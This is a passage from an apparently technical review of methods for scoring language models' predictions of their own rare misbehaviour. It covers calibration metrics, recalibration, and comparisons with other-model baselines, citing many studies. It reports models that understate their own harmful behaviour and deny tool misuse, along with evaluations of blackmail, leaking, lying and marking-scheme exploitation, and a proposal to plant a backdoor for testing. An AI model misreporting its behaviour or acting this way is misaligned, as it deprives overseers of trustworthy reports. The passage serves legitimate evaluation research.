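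The experimenter can instead give every bin the same number of inputs. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), this makes estimates of ECE less biased, but it does not help when there are too few events. With ten bins of 1,000 inputs each, nine of the exact predictor's bins come from group A and contain one misbehaviour each on average, so about three of the nine will contain none. In a test of 1,000 inputs, with 100 per bin, about eight will contain none. The last bin mixes groups B and C, so errors there can still cancel.

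A linear axis adds to the problem, since on a graph 10 centimetres wide, less than a tenth of a millimetre separates 0.01% from 0.1%. ECE also depends on differences rather than ratios. Matsubara, Tax and colleagues (2023) point out in *TCE* that predicting 0.01% when the observed frequency is 1% gives a smaller gap than predicting 49% when it is 50%. On the example set, understating group A's rate tenfold raises the exact predictor's ECE from 0 to only 0.0008.

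Some variants of ECE leave out stated probabilities below a threshold such as 1%. According to the review, this suits problems with many possible classes, where most of the probabilities are tiny and would otherwise dominate the score. For rare misbehaviour, the threshold would discard the exact predictor's answers for group A and all of the denier's answers.

### Logarithmic axes and intervals

With logarithmic scales on both axes, a tenfold error is the same distance from the diagonal everywhere. On a linear graph, the alarmist's largest error appears to be in group C, where it predicts 90% instead of 30%. On a logarithmic graph, its largest error is in group A, where it overstates the rate by a factor of 50. Bins on a logarithmic graph should widen by a constant factor. For example, boundaries at 0.05%, 0.5%, 5% and 50% would put groups A, B and C in separate bins for the exact predictor.

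A logarithmic axis has no zero, so it cannot show the predictions of a model that always answers 0, or a bin with no observed misbehaviour. The experimenter can list answers of 0 separately and mark a bin with no observed misbehaviour at its upper confidence limit. For a bin with 1,000 clean runs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3%.

The other bins need intervals too. The next table gives exact 95% intervals for the example set, assuming that the number of misbehaviours equals its expected value.

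| Group | True rate | One run per input | Ten runs per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.19% | 0.08% to 0.12% |
| B | 2% | 1.2% to 3.1% | 1.7% to 2.3% |
| C | 30% | 21% to 40% | 27% to 33% |

Even one run per input is enough to reveal a tenfold error in group A. Repeated runs narrow the intervals and also give a measured rate for each input, which shows variation that is lost in a bin's average. With 100 runs per input, the inputs for which the peer's prediction is 4.8% would fall into two clusters, one near 2% and one near 30%.

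When inputs in a bin have different rates, treating all runs as independent gives the wrong standard error. For the peer's 1,000 suspicious inputs with ten runs each, it gives 0.21 percentage points, but the correct figure is 0.33 if the inputs are a sample from a larger log. A bootstrap that resamples whole inputs, together with all their runs, avoids this mistake.

Chance also affects ECE. With one run per input, the exact predictor's measured ECE averages about 0.0009 instead of 0, and the peer's averages 0.0007. The peer's is lower because it has fewer groups in which chance can produce a gap. With 1,000 inputs, the exact predictor's average rises to 0.003, about half the denier's. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) similarly found that a perfectly calibrated model can have a higher measured error than a mediocre one when data are scarce. The experimenter can estimate how much of an observed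 ECE could be due to chance by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the stated probabilities and recalculating ECE each time.

Matsubara and colleagues replace the gap with a binomial test and report the percentage of predictions that differ significantly from the observed frequency in their bin. If each stated probability has its own bin, the tenfold understatement of group A would make the predictions for 90% of inputs fail the test, despite its ECE of 0.0008. The result depends on the amount of data, because with enough runs even a trivial error becomes statistically significant.

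An *isotonic fit* doesn't require choosing bins. It fits the outcomes as closely as possible with a curve that never falls as the stated probability rises. The algorithm sorts inputs by stated probability and merges neighbours whenever the observed frequency would otherwise go down. The fit is unreliable near zero because every input ranked below the first misbehaviour gets a fitted rate of exactly 0. Suppose a predictor gives the 9,000 inputs in group A slightly different probabilities that carry no information, and the model misbehaves on nine of them. On average, about 900 inputs would have a fitted rate of 0, and a later misbehaviour on any of them would make the log loss infinite.

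### Repairing the alarmist

*Recalibration* replaces each stated probability *s* with a corrected value *g*(*s*). If *g* is strictly increasing, the inputs stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change. For the alarmist, the right function turns 5% into 0.1%, 30% into 2% and 90% into 30%, which makes its predictions identical to the exact predictor's.

The denier gives the same answer for every input, so recalibration can only replace it with another constant. Changing its 0% to 0.57% brings its ECE to 0 but leaves its AUROC at 0.5. Recalibration doesn't improve the peer, because the peer is already calibrated and no function of its answers can separate group B from group C.

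The repair requires runs on inputs for which the predictor has already stated a probability, plus a separate set of runs to test it fairly. One pass over the example set yields only about nine misbehaviours from group A, so the corrected value for that group could easily be off by 50%.

A formula with few adjustable numbers needs less data, but it may have the wrong shape. A common choice, *Platt scaling*, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the odds. If the line is exactly right for groups A and C, it turns the alarmist's 30% for group B into 1.2% instead of 2%.

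Recalibration can also make predictions worse. Manokhin applied a method based on isotonic fits to two widely used classifiers. It reduced log loss by 12.6% on average (10.8% in another of the paper's tables) for XGBoost, which was poorly calibrated, but increased it by 2.1% for CatBoost, which was already well calibrated. AUROC fell by 0.6% for both, probably because isotonic fits can turn different predictions into ties.

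A repaired predictor may be wrong again on new kinds of input. The peer's 4.8% is correct only while nine in ten of its suspicious inputs come from group B. If nine in ten came from group C in a new log, the peer would still state 4.8%, but the true frequency would be 27%. The repaired alarmist would still be correct after this change, because each of its answers corresponds to a single rate. It would be wrong if it also answered "30%" for a new type of coding task on which the model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs.

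Cruz and colleagues note that the same scores cannot in general be calibrated for several populations at once. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that language models' risk estimates within one domain are often consistently too high or consistently too low. A correction fitted in one domain may therefore work well there, but the experimenter should refit and recheck it for each new domain.

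### Answer scales that cannot express 0.1%

On Gondil's scale, "no" with a confidence of 5 could mean any rate of misbehaviour from 0 to several per cent. An experimenter can recalibrate that answer by measuring the average rate across the inputs that received it, but recalibration cannot distinguish those inputs from one another.

If the exact predictor had to answer in whole percentages, rounding group A's rate down to 0 would give it an ECE of 0.0009. Answering 1% instead would raise its ECE to 0.0081, which is worse than the denier's, even though the predictor would still rank the inputs perfectly.

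| Form of answer | Smallest rate above 0 | Best answer for group A |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with confidence from 1 to 5 | no numerical meaning | "no", 5 |
| Scale from 0 to 20 | 5% | 0 |
| Whole percentage | 1% | 0% or 1% |
| Share of "yes" in 100 replies | 1% | usually 0% |
| Expected count in 10,000 runs | 0.01% | 10 |
| Probability of the "yes" token | practically unlimited | 0.1% |

The two entries about "yes" replies assume that the model answers as though it had played through one run.

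When models state their confidence as a percentage, they mostly use a few whole numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its confidence ratings, and no model used more than 28 different numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions but answered only 79% of those correctly.

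Dai and Wang then varied the scale and found that 0 to 20 was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, and 0 to 5 the worst. But correct answers are common, and for rare misbehaviour a scale from 0 to 20 would put groups A and B together at 0. Allowing decimals may not help much, because models still preferred round numbers on irregular scales such as 0 to 73. Asking for an order of magnitude, such as one in 100 or one in 10,000, would at least make the round numbers useful, though this needs testing.

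*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher numbers to probability words than people do. A reader who sees "very unlikely" in a model's prediction may therefore assume a lower rate than the model would give as a number.

The probability of the "yes" token can be as low as 0.1%, but it may still be inaccurate. Cruz and colleagues asked 17 models to predict facts about people in US census data, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. In models trained to follow instructions, the probabilities of the answer tokens were too extreme. Asking the models to state a probability as a number gave better calibration but slightly worse ranking. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) concludes that token probabilities and stated probabilities are not interchangeable and that researchers should report which one they tested.

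Little of this work concerns rare events. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) comes closer. Its models share the probabilities of their next moves, some of which are rare. For GPT-4.1-mini, estimating these probabilities from repeated replies worked better than asking the model for them directly, and about as well as recalibrating the probabilities it stated. For GPT-5.4-nano, using repeated replies and asking directly worked about equally well. However, measuring a rate of 0.1% from repeated replies takes thousands of queries.

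### Predicting success at coding tasks

A related test of self-prediction shows how a model can do well on one of calibration and ranking but not the other. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave models 1,140 short Python tasks and asked for the probability, from 0% to 100%, that they would solve each one. They told the model not to solve the task yet and warned it that a failure after a confident prediction would have serious consequences. The model then attempted each task in a separate prompt. Like Binder and colleagues, they allowed no reasoning before the prediction.

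Every model overestimated its success rate, but most ranked the tasks better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and had higher AUROCs, while the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. Even so, most Claude models had lower AUROCs than several Llama and GPT models.

In another experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. A correct program earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1. Half of the tasks were within the model's ability. All models kept predicting success more than half the time, even after repeated failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half the offers and earned more, but its AUROC did not improve. The models' decisions mostly followed their stated probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities reflected what the models expected.

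An earlier companion post, *Do LLMs know what they're capable of?* (2025), separates the two problems by simulating the decisions. If GPT-4.1's probabilities are taken at face value, it accepts every contract and makes no profit on average. Accepting only contracts with a stated probability above 97% raises the expected profit to about $0.10 per contract, whereas perfect foresight would earn $0.50. Correcting the overconfidence recovers only a fifth of the possible profit because the model ranks tasks poorly. Even that may be an overestimate, since the threshold was chosen and tested on the same results.

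In the longest tasks, an agent had to fix faults in existing software using up to 70 commands. After each command, Barkan and colleagues asked it for a new prediction of how the run would end. They expected the predictions to improve, but only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, so showing an agent more of its own run does not guarantee a better prediction.

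Models often succeed at these tasks. Every model in the original Python test solved the same 271 tasks and failed the same 193, so each model's success rate was between 24% and 83%. The size of their overconfidence is therefore weak evidence about rare misbehaviour. A model that predicts 80% when the true rate is 60% overstates the rate by a third, but the same 20-point error on a true rate of 0.1% would overstate it by a factor of about 200. Models may also underestimate their rate of misbehaviour rather than overestimate it, since they tend to understate harmful behaviour.

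The ranking results may carry over to rare misbehaviour more easily, because AUROC does not depend directly on the base rate. That depends on whether a model can recognise a dangerous input as well as it recognises a hard task. When the companion post reweighted the Python tasks to make success rare, even the best threshold earned no more than declining every contract. But that calculation set the reward equal to the penalty, so accepting a contract was worthwhile only if success was more likely than failure. A developer who can easily rerun a suspicious input would do so at a much lower probability of misbehaviour, and could benefit from a ranking that was useless for choosing contracts.

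The Python test also doesn't establish the highest AUROC a predictor could reach. Barkan and colleagues ran each model once per task, and they acknowledge that the tasks may be inherently hard to tell apart. Several attempts at each task would show how far chance kept the models' AUROCs below 1.

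## Comparison with predictions by other models

If a developer finds most of the misbehaviour by rerunning the inputs that a model rates as most dangerous, the ratings are accurate enough for the developer to use, even if another model could have produced them. The same result is much weaker evidence that the model has special knowledge of itself. Any reader might guess that a request for help with a fraud is riskier than a request for a recipe, and the model may be guessing in the same way.

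The scores in the earlier sections measure accuracy. Testing whether a model has *privileged knowledge*, meaning knowledge about itself that outsiders lack, also requires comparing its predictions with those of other predictors. A model's *self-advantage* is how much better it predicts its own behaviour than an outside predictor with the same information does. A model can be accurate without any self-advantage if the dangerous inputs are obvious to everyone, and it can have a large self-advantage but still be too inaccurate to rely on.

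### Five baselines

| Baseline | Where the prediction comes from |
|---|---|
| Another model, same input | A different model reads the input and predicts what the target model would do |
| Cross-trained model | A different model makes the prediction after training on examples of the target's behaviour |
| Other models' measured rates | The experimenter runs other models on the input and averages their rates |
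| Generic question | The target answers the same question about AI agents in general |
| Text classifier | A small program, trained on inputs labelled with the target's behaviour, sees only the text |

If another model sees only the input, it may predict the target's behaviour less accurately than the target does, either because it is less capable or because it has no information about the target. Cross-training provides that information. To control for the difference in ability, the experimenter has to swap the two models and repeat the test.

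Other models' measured rates of misbehaviour don't depend on any model's predictions. They show how much of the target's behaviour follows from the situation, regardless of which model is in it. However, the experimenter has to run the other models on every input, which may be as impractical as running the target.

The generic question asks the same model to predict a different subject's behaviour, so differences in ability cannot affect the comparison. A text classifier shows how well misbehaviour can be predicted from an input's wording. If the classifier matches the model's self-predictions, they may rest only on that wording.

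### Self-prediction against cross-prediction

Binder and colleagues based their test for introspection on comparison with a cross-trained model. They count a model as knowing a fact about itself by introspection if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model, given the first model's training data, does not. In practice, they gave the cross-trained model examples of the first model's behaviour instead of its training data, and assumed the two were roughly equivalent.

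Each target trained on 30,000 questions about its own outputs, such as whether its answer would be an even number. A different model then trained on the same number and mix of questions about the target. Training a model to predict itself slightly changes its behaviour, so the other model learned from the target's behaviour after that change. The test questions came from six datasets that neither model had seen in training.

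| Target | Accuracy in predicting itself | Accuracy of the cross-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o is more capable than Llama, yet it predicted Llama much less well than Llama predicted itself. GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, so more data did not close the gap. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of only 0.8 percentage points in predicting itself.

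The advantage depended on training. Untrained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer, and GPT-4o scored 32.6%.

Binder and colleagues also compared the distribution of a model's predictions with the distribution of its outputs, using 20 samples of each per prompt. For Llama, the mean absolute difference was 23.0 before training and 8.7 after self-training. Cross-training reduced it only to 21.3. The improvement from self-training is surprising, because the training answers came from runs at temperature 0 and so contained no information about less likely outputs. All three figures come from one task, continuing a list of animals, and one property, the second letter of the answer, and Llama improved less on other properties.

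In a further experiment, they changed the self-trained GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about the model itself. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting the old behaviour.

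The advantage did not extend to the task closest to misbehaviour. When Llama had to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answer, it was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 76.5% for the cross-trained GPT-4o and 50% for guessing. Llama's predictions were therefore informative, but another model could have made them just as well. For some properties of long outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review, trained models did no better than always giving the most common answer.

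### Twelve models and nine evaluations

Blandfort and Pawar tested models without special training, on behaviour closer to what developers worry about. Their nine evaluations cover demographic bias, misuse of tools under pressure, exam accuracy, giving in to a user's pushback, exploiting a flawed marking scheme, two measures from the airline help desk, lying under pressure, and a set of scenarios involving blackmail, leaking and lethal inaction. Six of the twelve model entries are small and medium-sized models. The other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without step-by-step reasoning.

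The models had to predict a rate for each *condition*, which is usually a group of similar inputs rather than one fixed input. In the pushback test, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and its rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandons when the user disagrees. The main score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates across conditions, averaged over combinations of model and evaluation. A predictor that predicts the same rate for every condition scores 0. Blandfort and Pawar left out combinations where behaviour was almost constant or the noise ceiling was too low.

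They chose the settings for each of the fifteen prediction methods on one part of the data, wrote down thirteen expectations, and then scored the methods once on the held-back data. Nine expectations held, one held partly and three failed.

| Information given | Who makes the prediction, and about whom | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
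| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured rates on other conditions | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
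| None | Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Giving the model more information improved its predictions, but asking it about itself did not. When the model could see the exact items, asking about itself scored 0.03 lower than asking the generic question, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to +0.03. Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted better from a model's record than the model itself did. That could reflect Sonnet's ability, so Blandfort and Pawar had six models read one another's records. On average, the models predicted no better from their own record (0.24) than from another model's (0.25).

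The score of 0.35 for other models' answers benefits from averaging several answers, which cancels some of their individual errors. The model's own answer has no such benefit, so scoring one model's answers at a time gives a fairer comparison. Scored this way, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models, a self-advantage of 0.02. On the data used for choosing settings, the advantage had been largest for tool misuse and exam accuracy. In the final test it was −0.11 for tool misuse and 0.03 for exam accuracy, so the earlier pattern was probably chance.

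Larger models did not clearly do better. On the four evaluations suitable for comparison, frontier models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than those of smaller models, with an interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so larger models could still be moderately better.

### What a self-prediction adds

A model's answer might still contain something that other models' behaviour does not. To test this, Blandfort and Pawar calculated a *partial correlation*, which removes from both the prediction and the measured rates whatever follows linearly from other models' average behaviour. With *r<sub>sy</sub>* for the correlation between self-prediction and behaviour, and *m* for the other models' average, it is

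(*r<sub>sy</sub>* − *r<sub>sm</sub>r<sub>ym</sub>*)/√((1 − *r<sub>sm</sub>*²)(1 − *r<sub>ym</sub>*²)).

The average was 0.12 (interval 0.05 to 0.20) for self-predictions made with the exact items in view, and the value was positive in 52 of 87 combinations. For self-reports made from a description alone, the average was 0.04, which is compatible with zero.

The result of 0.12 shows that asking the model adds a little information, but not that the information is about the model itself. The partial correlation includes anything predictive that the other models' average misses, so a model that reads test items carefully could score above zero even if it had no information about its own tendencies.

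Models consistently gave more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they stated for themselves were 15 percentage points lower when they were shown a description and 9 points lower when they were shown the exact items. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, they stated higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the final results, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons they had planned.

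When misbehaviour is rare, such denial can leave no ranking of the conditions. On tool misuse, models given a description all answered 0 for themselves in every condition, while their answers about AI agents in general correlated at 0.26 with their own behaviour. When the models saw the exact items, the correlations were 0.06 for answers about themselves and 0.43 for answers about AI agents in general. Asking about AI agents in general is therefore more useful to a developer who only wants a warning about tool misuse, whatever the model may know about itself.

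### How much there was to know

A self-advantage of 0.02 is weak evidence against self-knowledge if the models all behave alike. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation in a model's behaviour is specific to that model with

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*<sub>pool</sub>/*c*)²,

where *r*<sub>pool</sub> is the correlation between the model's measured rates and other models' average, and *c* is the noise ceiling. Without measurement noise, a model that knew its own rates exactly would have a correlation of 1, and the other models' average would have a correlation of √(1 − share). The difference is the largest self-advantage that anyone could observe over that baseline.

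| Evaluation | Model-specific share | Largest possible self-advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Exam accuracy | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Exploiting the marking scheme | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Tool misuse | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Demographic bias | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Even perfect self-knowledge of exam accuracy would barely show up in this comparison. The lack of a self-advantage on tool misuse and demographic bias is more informative, because the models differed enough on those behaviours for an advantage to show.

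The highest share, about 0.97, was for policy violations at the airline help desk. Other models' behaviour did not predict a model's violations there (correlation −0.09), and the models' own predictions, made with the items in view, reached a correlation of only 0.11. But the final test had only seven conditions, and the models saw only the opening of a long interaction. The share is also an upper limit on what self-knowledge could contribute, since models may be unable to report some of the stable differences between them.

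Blandfort and Pawar use other models' measured behaviour to separate shared from model-specific behaviour, not as a standard that self-prediction has to beat. A self-prediction with a correlation of 0.4 could be valuable where nobody has run the other models, even if their measured behaviour would have had a correlation of 0.5.

### Training changes the behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, following Binder and colleagues. The models learned to predict how much more often they would affirm something when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". All four got better at predicting this for categories of question they had not seen in training, but the training also changed the tendency itself.

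This creates two possible right answers, the model's old behaviour before training and its new behaviour after it. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.95 with its old behaviour and 0.85 with its new behaviour, so they partly described its old behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B's behaviour changed the most. Blandfort and Pawar report that its predictions correlated at 0.93 with its new behaviour and 0.74 with its old behaviour. They describe it as another model that partly reports its old behaviour, but these correlations look more like the earlier finding that GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour.

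Training can also make a model easier for everyone to predict. After training, the correlation between Gemma 4 31B's self-reports on demographic bias and its actual behaviour rose by 0.41. The correlation between other models' average behaviour and Gemma's, which can be measured without asking Gemma anything, rose by 0.12 because Gemma had become more like the others. Subtracting this leaves a gain of 0.29 that may be specific to Gemma. Binder and colleagues considered the same problem and found that their results held when they matched the variety of outputs before and after training.

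Blandfort and Pawar then used the same kind of training as Binder and colleagues to teach Llama 3.3 70B to predict a property of its next response to one prompt. Its accuracy rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its reports about itself and its measured rates rose only from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting one response and knowing one's typical behaviour across many situations seem to be separate skills.

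They offer a hypothesis to explain this. While reading a single prompt, a model already computes much of what it needs for its next response, so training only has to connect that information to the answer. The model may not compute a rate over many situations while processing one prompt, in which case it can only memorise the rate. The misbehaviour rate *p*(*x*) falls between these two cases, since it concerns a single input but many possible outputs. The calibration result for Llama suggests that a trained model may have some access to its less likely outputs, but that test only covered outputs with probabilities of several per cent or more, because 20 samples are too few to measure anything rarer.

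### Disagreement over privileged knowledge

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could predict the effect of a specific change to its prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. A model shown the original conversation would have to predict whether the renaming would matter.

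Karvonen and colleagues counted a change as effective if it moved the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it moved the rate by at most 15. They left out the cases in between, so chance affected their labels much less than it affects a label based on a single sample. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 such cases about themselves and the same number about each other. In both directions, the model trained on cases about the other did as well as the model trained on cases about itself.

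Claude Opus 4.8 read the same conversation and did about as well as the trained models, despite having no training on either target. In a related test with Gemma 3 27B as the target, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.82 using only the conversation. A capable model can therefore find much of the useful evidence in the text.

The result conflicts with another experiment on the same two models. Karvonen and colleagues report that *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026) found a self-advantage when the models predicted whether removing a planted hint would change their answers. They are unsure why the results differ. The self-advantage may be fragile, since Binder and colleagues found none in a similar test with other models. Alternatively, both models may first have to learn how the target generally behaves, and privileged information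 may help only after that. Learning the general pattern takes much less data when every question is about a hint.

The evidence on predictions of correctness is also mixed. According to Binder and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) compared self- and cross-prediction of whether a model would know an answer, and found mixed but generally positive results in models of about GPT-3's ability. In Blandfort and Pawar's exam test, a model's predictions about itself with the questions in view scored 0.43, compared with 0.62 for the average of other models' answers and 0.83 for those other models' measured accuracy. But the model-specific share shows that the models mostly found the same subjects hard, which leaves little room for an advantage from self-prediction.

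The clearest recent evidence in favour comes from explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's judgement on a case that differed in one or two features, both with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

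(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without)/(1 − accuracy without).

The models' own explanations removed 11% to 37% of the errors. To look for privileged knowledge, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same original answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by margins ranging from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. The 95% interval excluded zero in every family.

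The advantage is small, because other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Some of it may come from the models' access to their own written reasoning, although the Gemma 3 models did not reason before answering and still had an advantage. The advantage was also found in explanations of ordinary judgements rather than misbehaviour. On moral dilemmas, explanations removed only 6% of the errors. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men rather than steer it into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the car was heading for the women instead, it chose to steer into the men.

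Mayne and colleagues do not ask a model to predict its own behaviour, so their result does not contradict Blandfort and Pawar, who found no self-advantage. A model's explanation may reveal something about how it decides even if the model cannot use that to estimate how often it will misbehave. The conflict over planted hints is harder to resolve this way, because the two conflicting experiments trained the same two models to predict changes in their answers.

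### Baselines that see only the text

An experimenter can also compare self-predictions with a probe's predictions. How to interpret the result depends on where the probe gets its information. A probe on the model's later internal activations uses some of the model's own processing, unlike an outside predictor. If the probe predicts misbehaviour better than the model's answers do, the model probably has information that its answers leave out. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this test as the next step for open models.

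A probe on an *input embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the text, can serve as an outside baseline. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reports that such probes match the accuracy of models' self-reports. In that case, the accuracy of the self-reports is not evidence of privileged knowledge, because a predictor can achieve it from the text alone. The match also doesn't prove that the model makes its predictions without using information about its own tendencies, since two predictors can reach the same score in different ways.

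The comparison is fair only if both predictors have been trained on the same examples. A probe learns from inputs labelled with the target's past behaviour, while a model that just answers a question has not been trained on those labels. If a probe beats an untrained model, the developer should probably use the probe, but the researcher still needs to train the model on the same labels before concluding anything about self-knowledge. Both predictors also need testing on new kinds of input, where a classifier that relies on particular words may fail.

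### Similarity between models

Similarity between models can hide self-knowledge, as on the exam questions, where a model that described itself perfectly would also describe the others. Similarity can also give a model an advantage at predicting itself even if it has no particular beliefs about itself. If a model answers every question about an AI's behaviour by working out what it would do itself, it will predict similar models well and different ones badly, and it will predict itself best because no other model is as similar to it.

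Blandfort and Pawar found signs of this when they showed models the exact exam questions and asked them to predict the score of another, named model. The predictions correlated more strongly with the predicting model's own results (0.28) than with those of the model it was asked about (0.21). This finding is only suggestive, because it comes from the data used to choose settings, and the related self-advantage on exam questions did not reappear in the final test.

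If models do answer in this way, the generic question is a weaker control than it seems, because a model might consult its own inclinations both when asked about itself and when asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar rewrote the descriptions in the third person so that they would not invite the model to imagine itself in the situation, and the scores when it saw the exact items stayed between 0.37 and 0.38. But the model still read the original items, so it could have reacted to them. Equal scores on the two questions show that naming the model does not improve the score, but not whether the model draws on its own reactions to answer both.

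Under Binder and colleagues' definition, a model that uses its own reactions as evidence has introspective access, because an outsider cannot use those reactions. Someone who expects self-knowledge to include knowing how one differs from others would not count this as self-knowledge. For recognising dangerous inputs, the distinction matters only when the reaction is misleading, for instance because the model reacts to the question by denying everything.

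It would be useful to test how well a closely related model, such as an earlier version of the target, predicts the target's behaviour. If it does nearly as well as the target itself, similarity accounts for most of the target's advantage over other models. Mayne and colleagues took their substitute explanations only from other model families, so their comparison cannot show whether an explanation from a closely related model would have done as well.

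### Self-advantage on the example set

In the example set, the exact predictor represents complete self-knowledge, and the peer represents an outsider that treats all 1,000 suspicious inputs alike. A keyword filter that flagged the same 1,000 inputs would score the same as the peer, so a researcher could not tell from the score whether a language model or a filter had made the predictions.

Suppose a third predictor, the *sibling*, is based on the rates of a related model, measured over enough runs to know them exactly. The related model has the same rates as the target on group A. It also misbehaves 30% of the time on 100 of the suspicious inputs and 2% of the time on the rest, but only 50 of those 100 inputs are in the target's group C, and the other 50 are in group B. The table uses single-sample labels for AUROC and precision.

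| Predictor | AUROC | Precision at 100 flags | Correlation with true rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.895 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Sibling | 0.883 | 16% | 0.57 |
| Peer | 0.873 | 4.8% | 0.47 |

The model's AUROC for predicting its own misbehaviour is only 0.02 higher than the peer's, but with 100 flags each, the model finds six times as much misbehaviour as the peer. The easy inputs in group A dominate AUROC, so the small gap does not show that the model lacks special knowledge of itself. With 1,000 flags, all three predictors do equally well.

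The size of a self-advantage therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the score used and the number of flags. An experimenter looking for privileged knowledge should include a comparison limited to inputs that outsiders find equally suspicious, such as those in groups B and C, where the peer does no better than guessing.

The example also shows that a positive partial correlation is not enough to establish that a predictor has access to the target's inner workings. The peer is a different model without such access, yet its predictions have a partial correlation of 0.28 with the target's true rates after controlling for the sibling's rates. The correlation is positive because the peer gives all the suspicious inputs the same rate, which corrects some of the sibling's mistakes about which of those inputs are worst.

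### Choosing a baseline

The choice of baseline depends on what somebody will do with the answer.

| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do the predictions contain any information? | Always stating the base rate |
| Does asking the model improve on a simple filter? | A text classifier trained on labelled inputs |
| Would it be better to ask or test a different model? | Another model's answers, or other models' measured rates |
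| Should the question name the model? | The same question about AI agents in general |
| Does the model have information that outsiders lack? | A cross-trained model with the same examples, with the two models also swapping roles |
| Does the advantage come from similarity? | A close relative of the target |

A developer can stop after the first four rows. If the target's own predictions identify misbehaviour that a filter misses, they are useful even if another model could have made them. The developer should also consider the resources each alternative needs. Other models' measured rates were the best predictor in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, but measuring them requires running every one of those models.

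Privileged knowledge matters in practice to a developer when the target behaves unlike other models, because outside predictors and rates measured on other models are then least reliable. If the target has a fault that no other model shares, such as a backdoor introduced by its own training, a developer cannot learn from other models' behaviour which inputs trigger it. A test for self-advantage should include inputs that trigger such a fault. An experimenter can create them by training a known fault into one copy of a model and using the unaltered copy as the baseline.

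## How published conclusions depend on the scoring

A model can predict its own refusals well by one score and badly by another. Models that behave worse can also describe themselves as worse even if none of them can recognise a dangerous input. Three experiments from 2026 illustrate these problems. Their published figures are detailed enough for a reader to calculate what each experiment would have shown with different scoring, but the papers do not include most of these calculations.

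### Sensitivity and criterion

Gondil scored refusal predictions with two measures from signal detection theory. The theory assumes that each input gives the predictor some amount of evidence, and that the predictor answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper on how models decide when to act, defines *sensitivity*, *d*′, as the distance between the evidence for positive cases and the evidence for negative ones, in units of their spread. The *criterion*, *c*, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two. With *H* for the hit rate and *F* for the false alarm rate,

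*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A negative criterion means the predictor leans towards "yes", which in Gondil's experiment is a prediction of refusal.

| Model | Accuracy | *d*′ | Criterion | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 3.25 | 0.33 | 0.017 |
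| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 3.51 | −0.42 | 0.048 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.095 |
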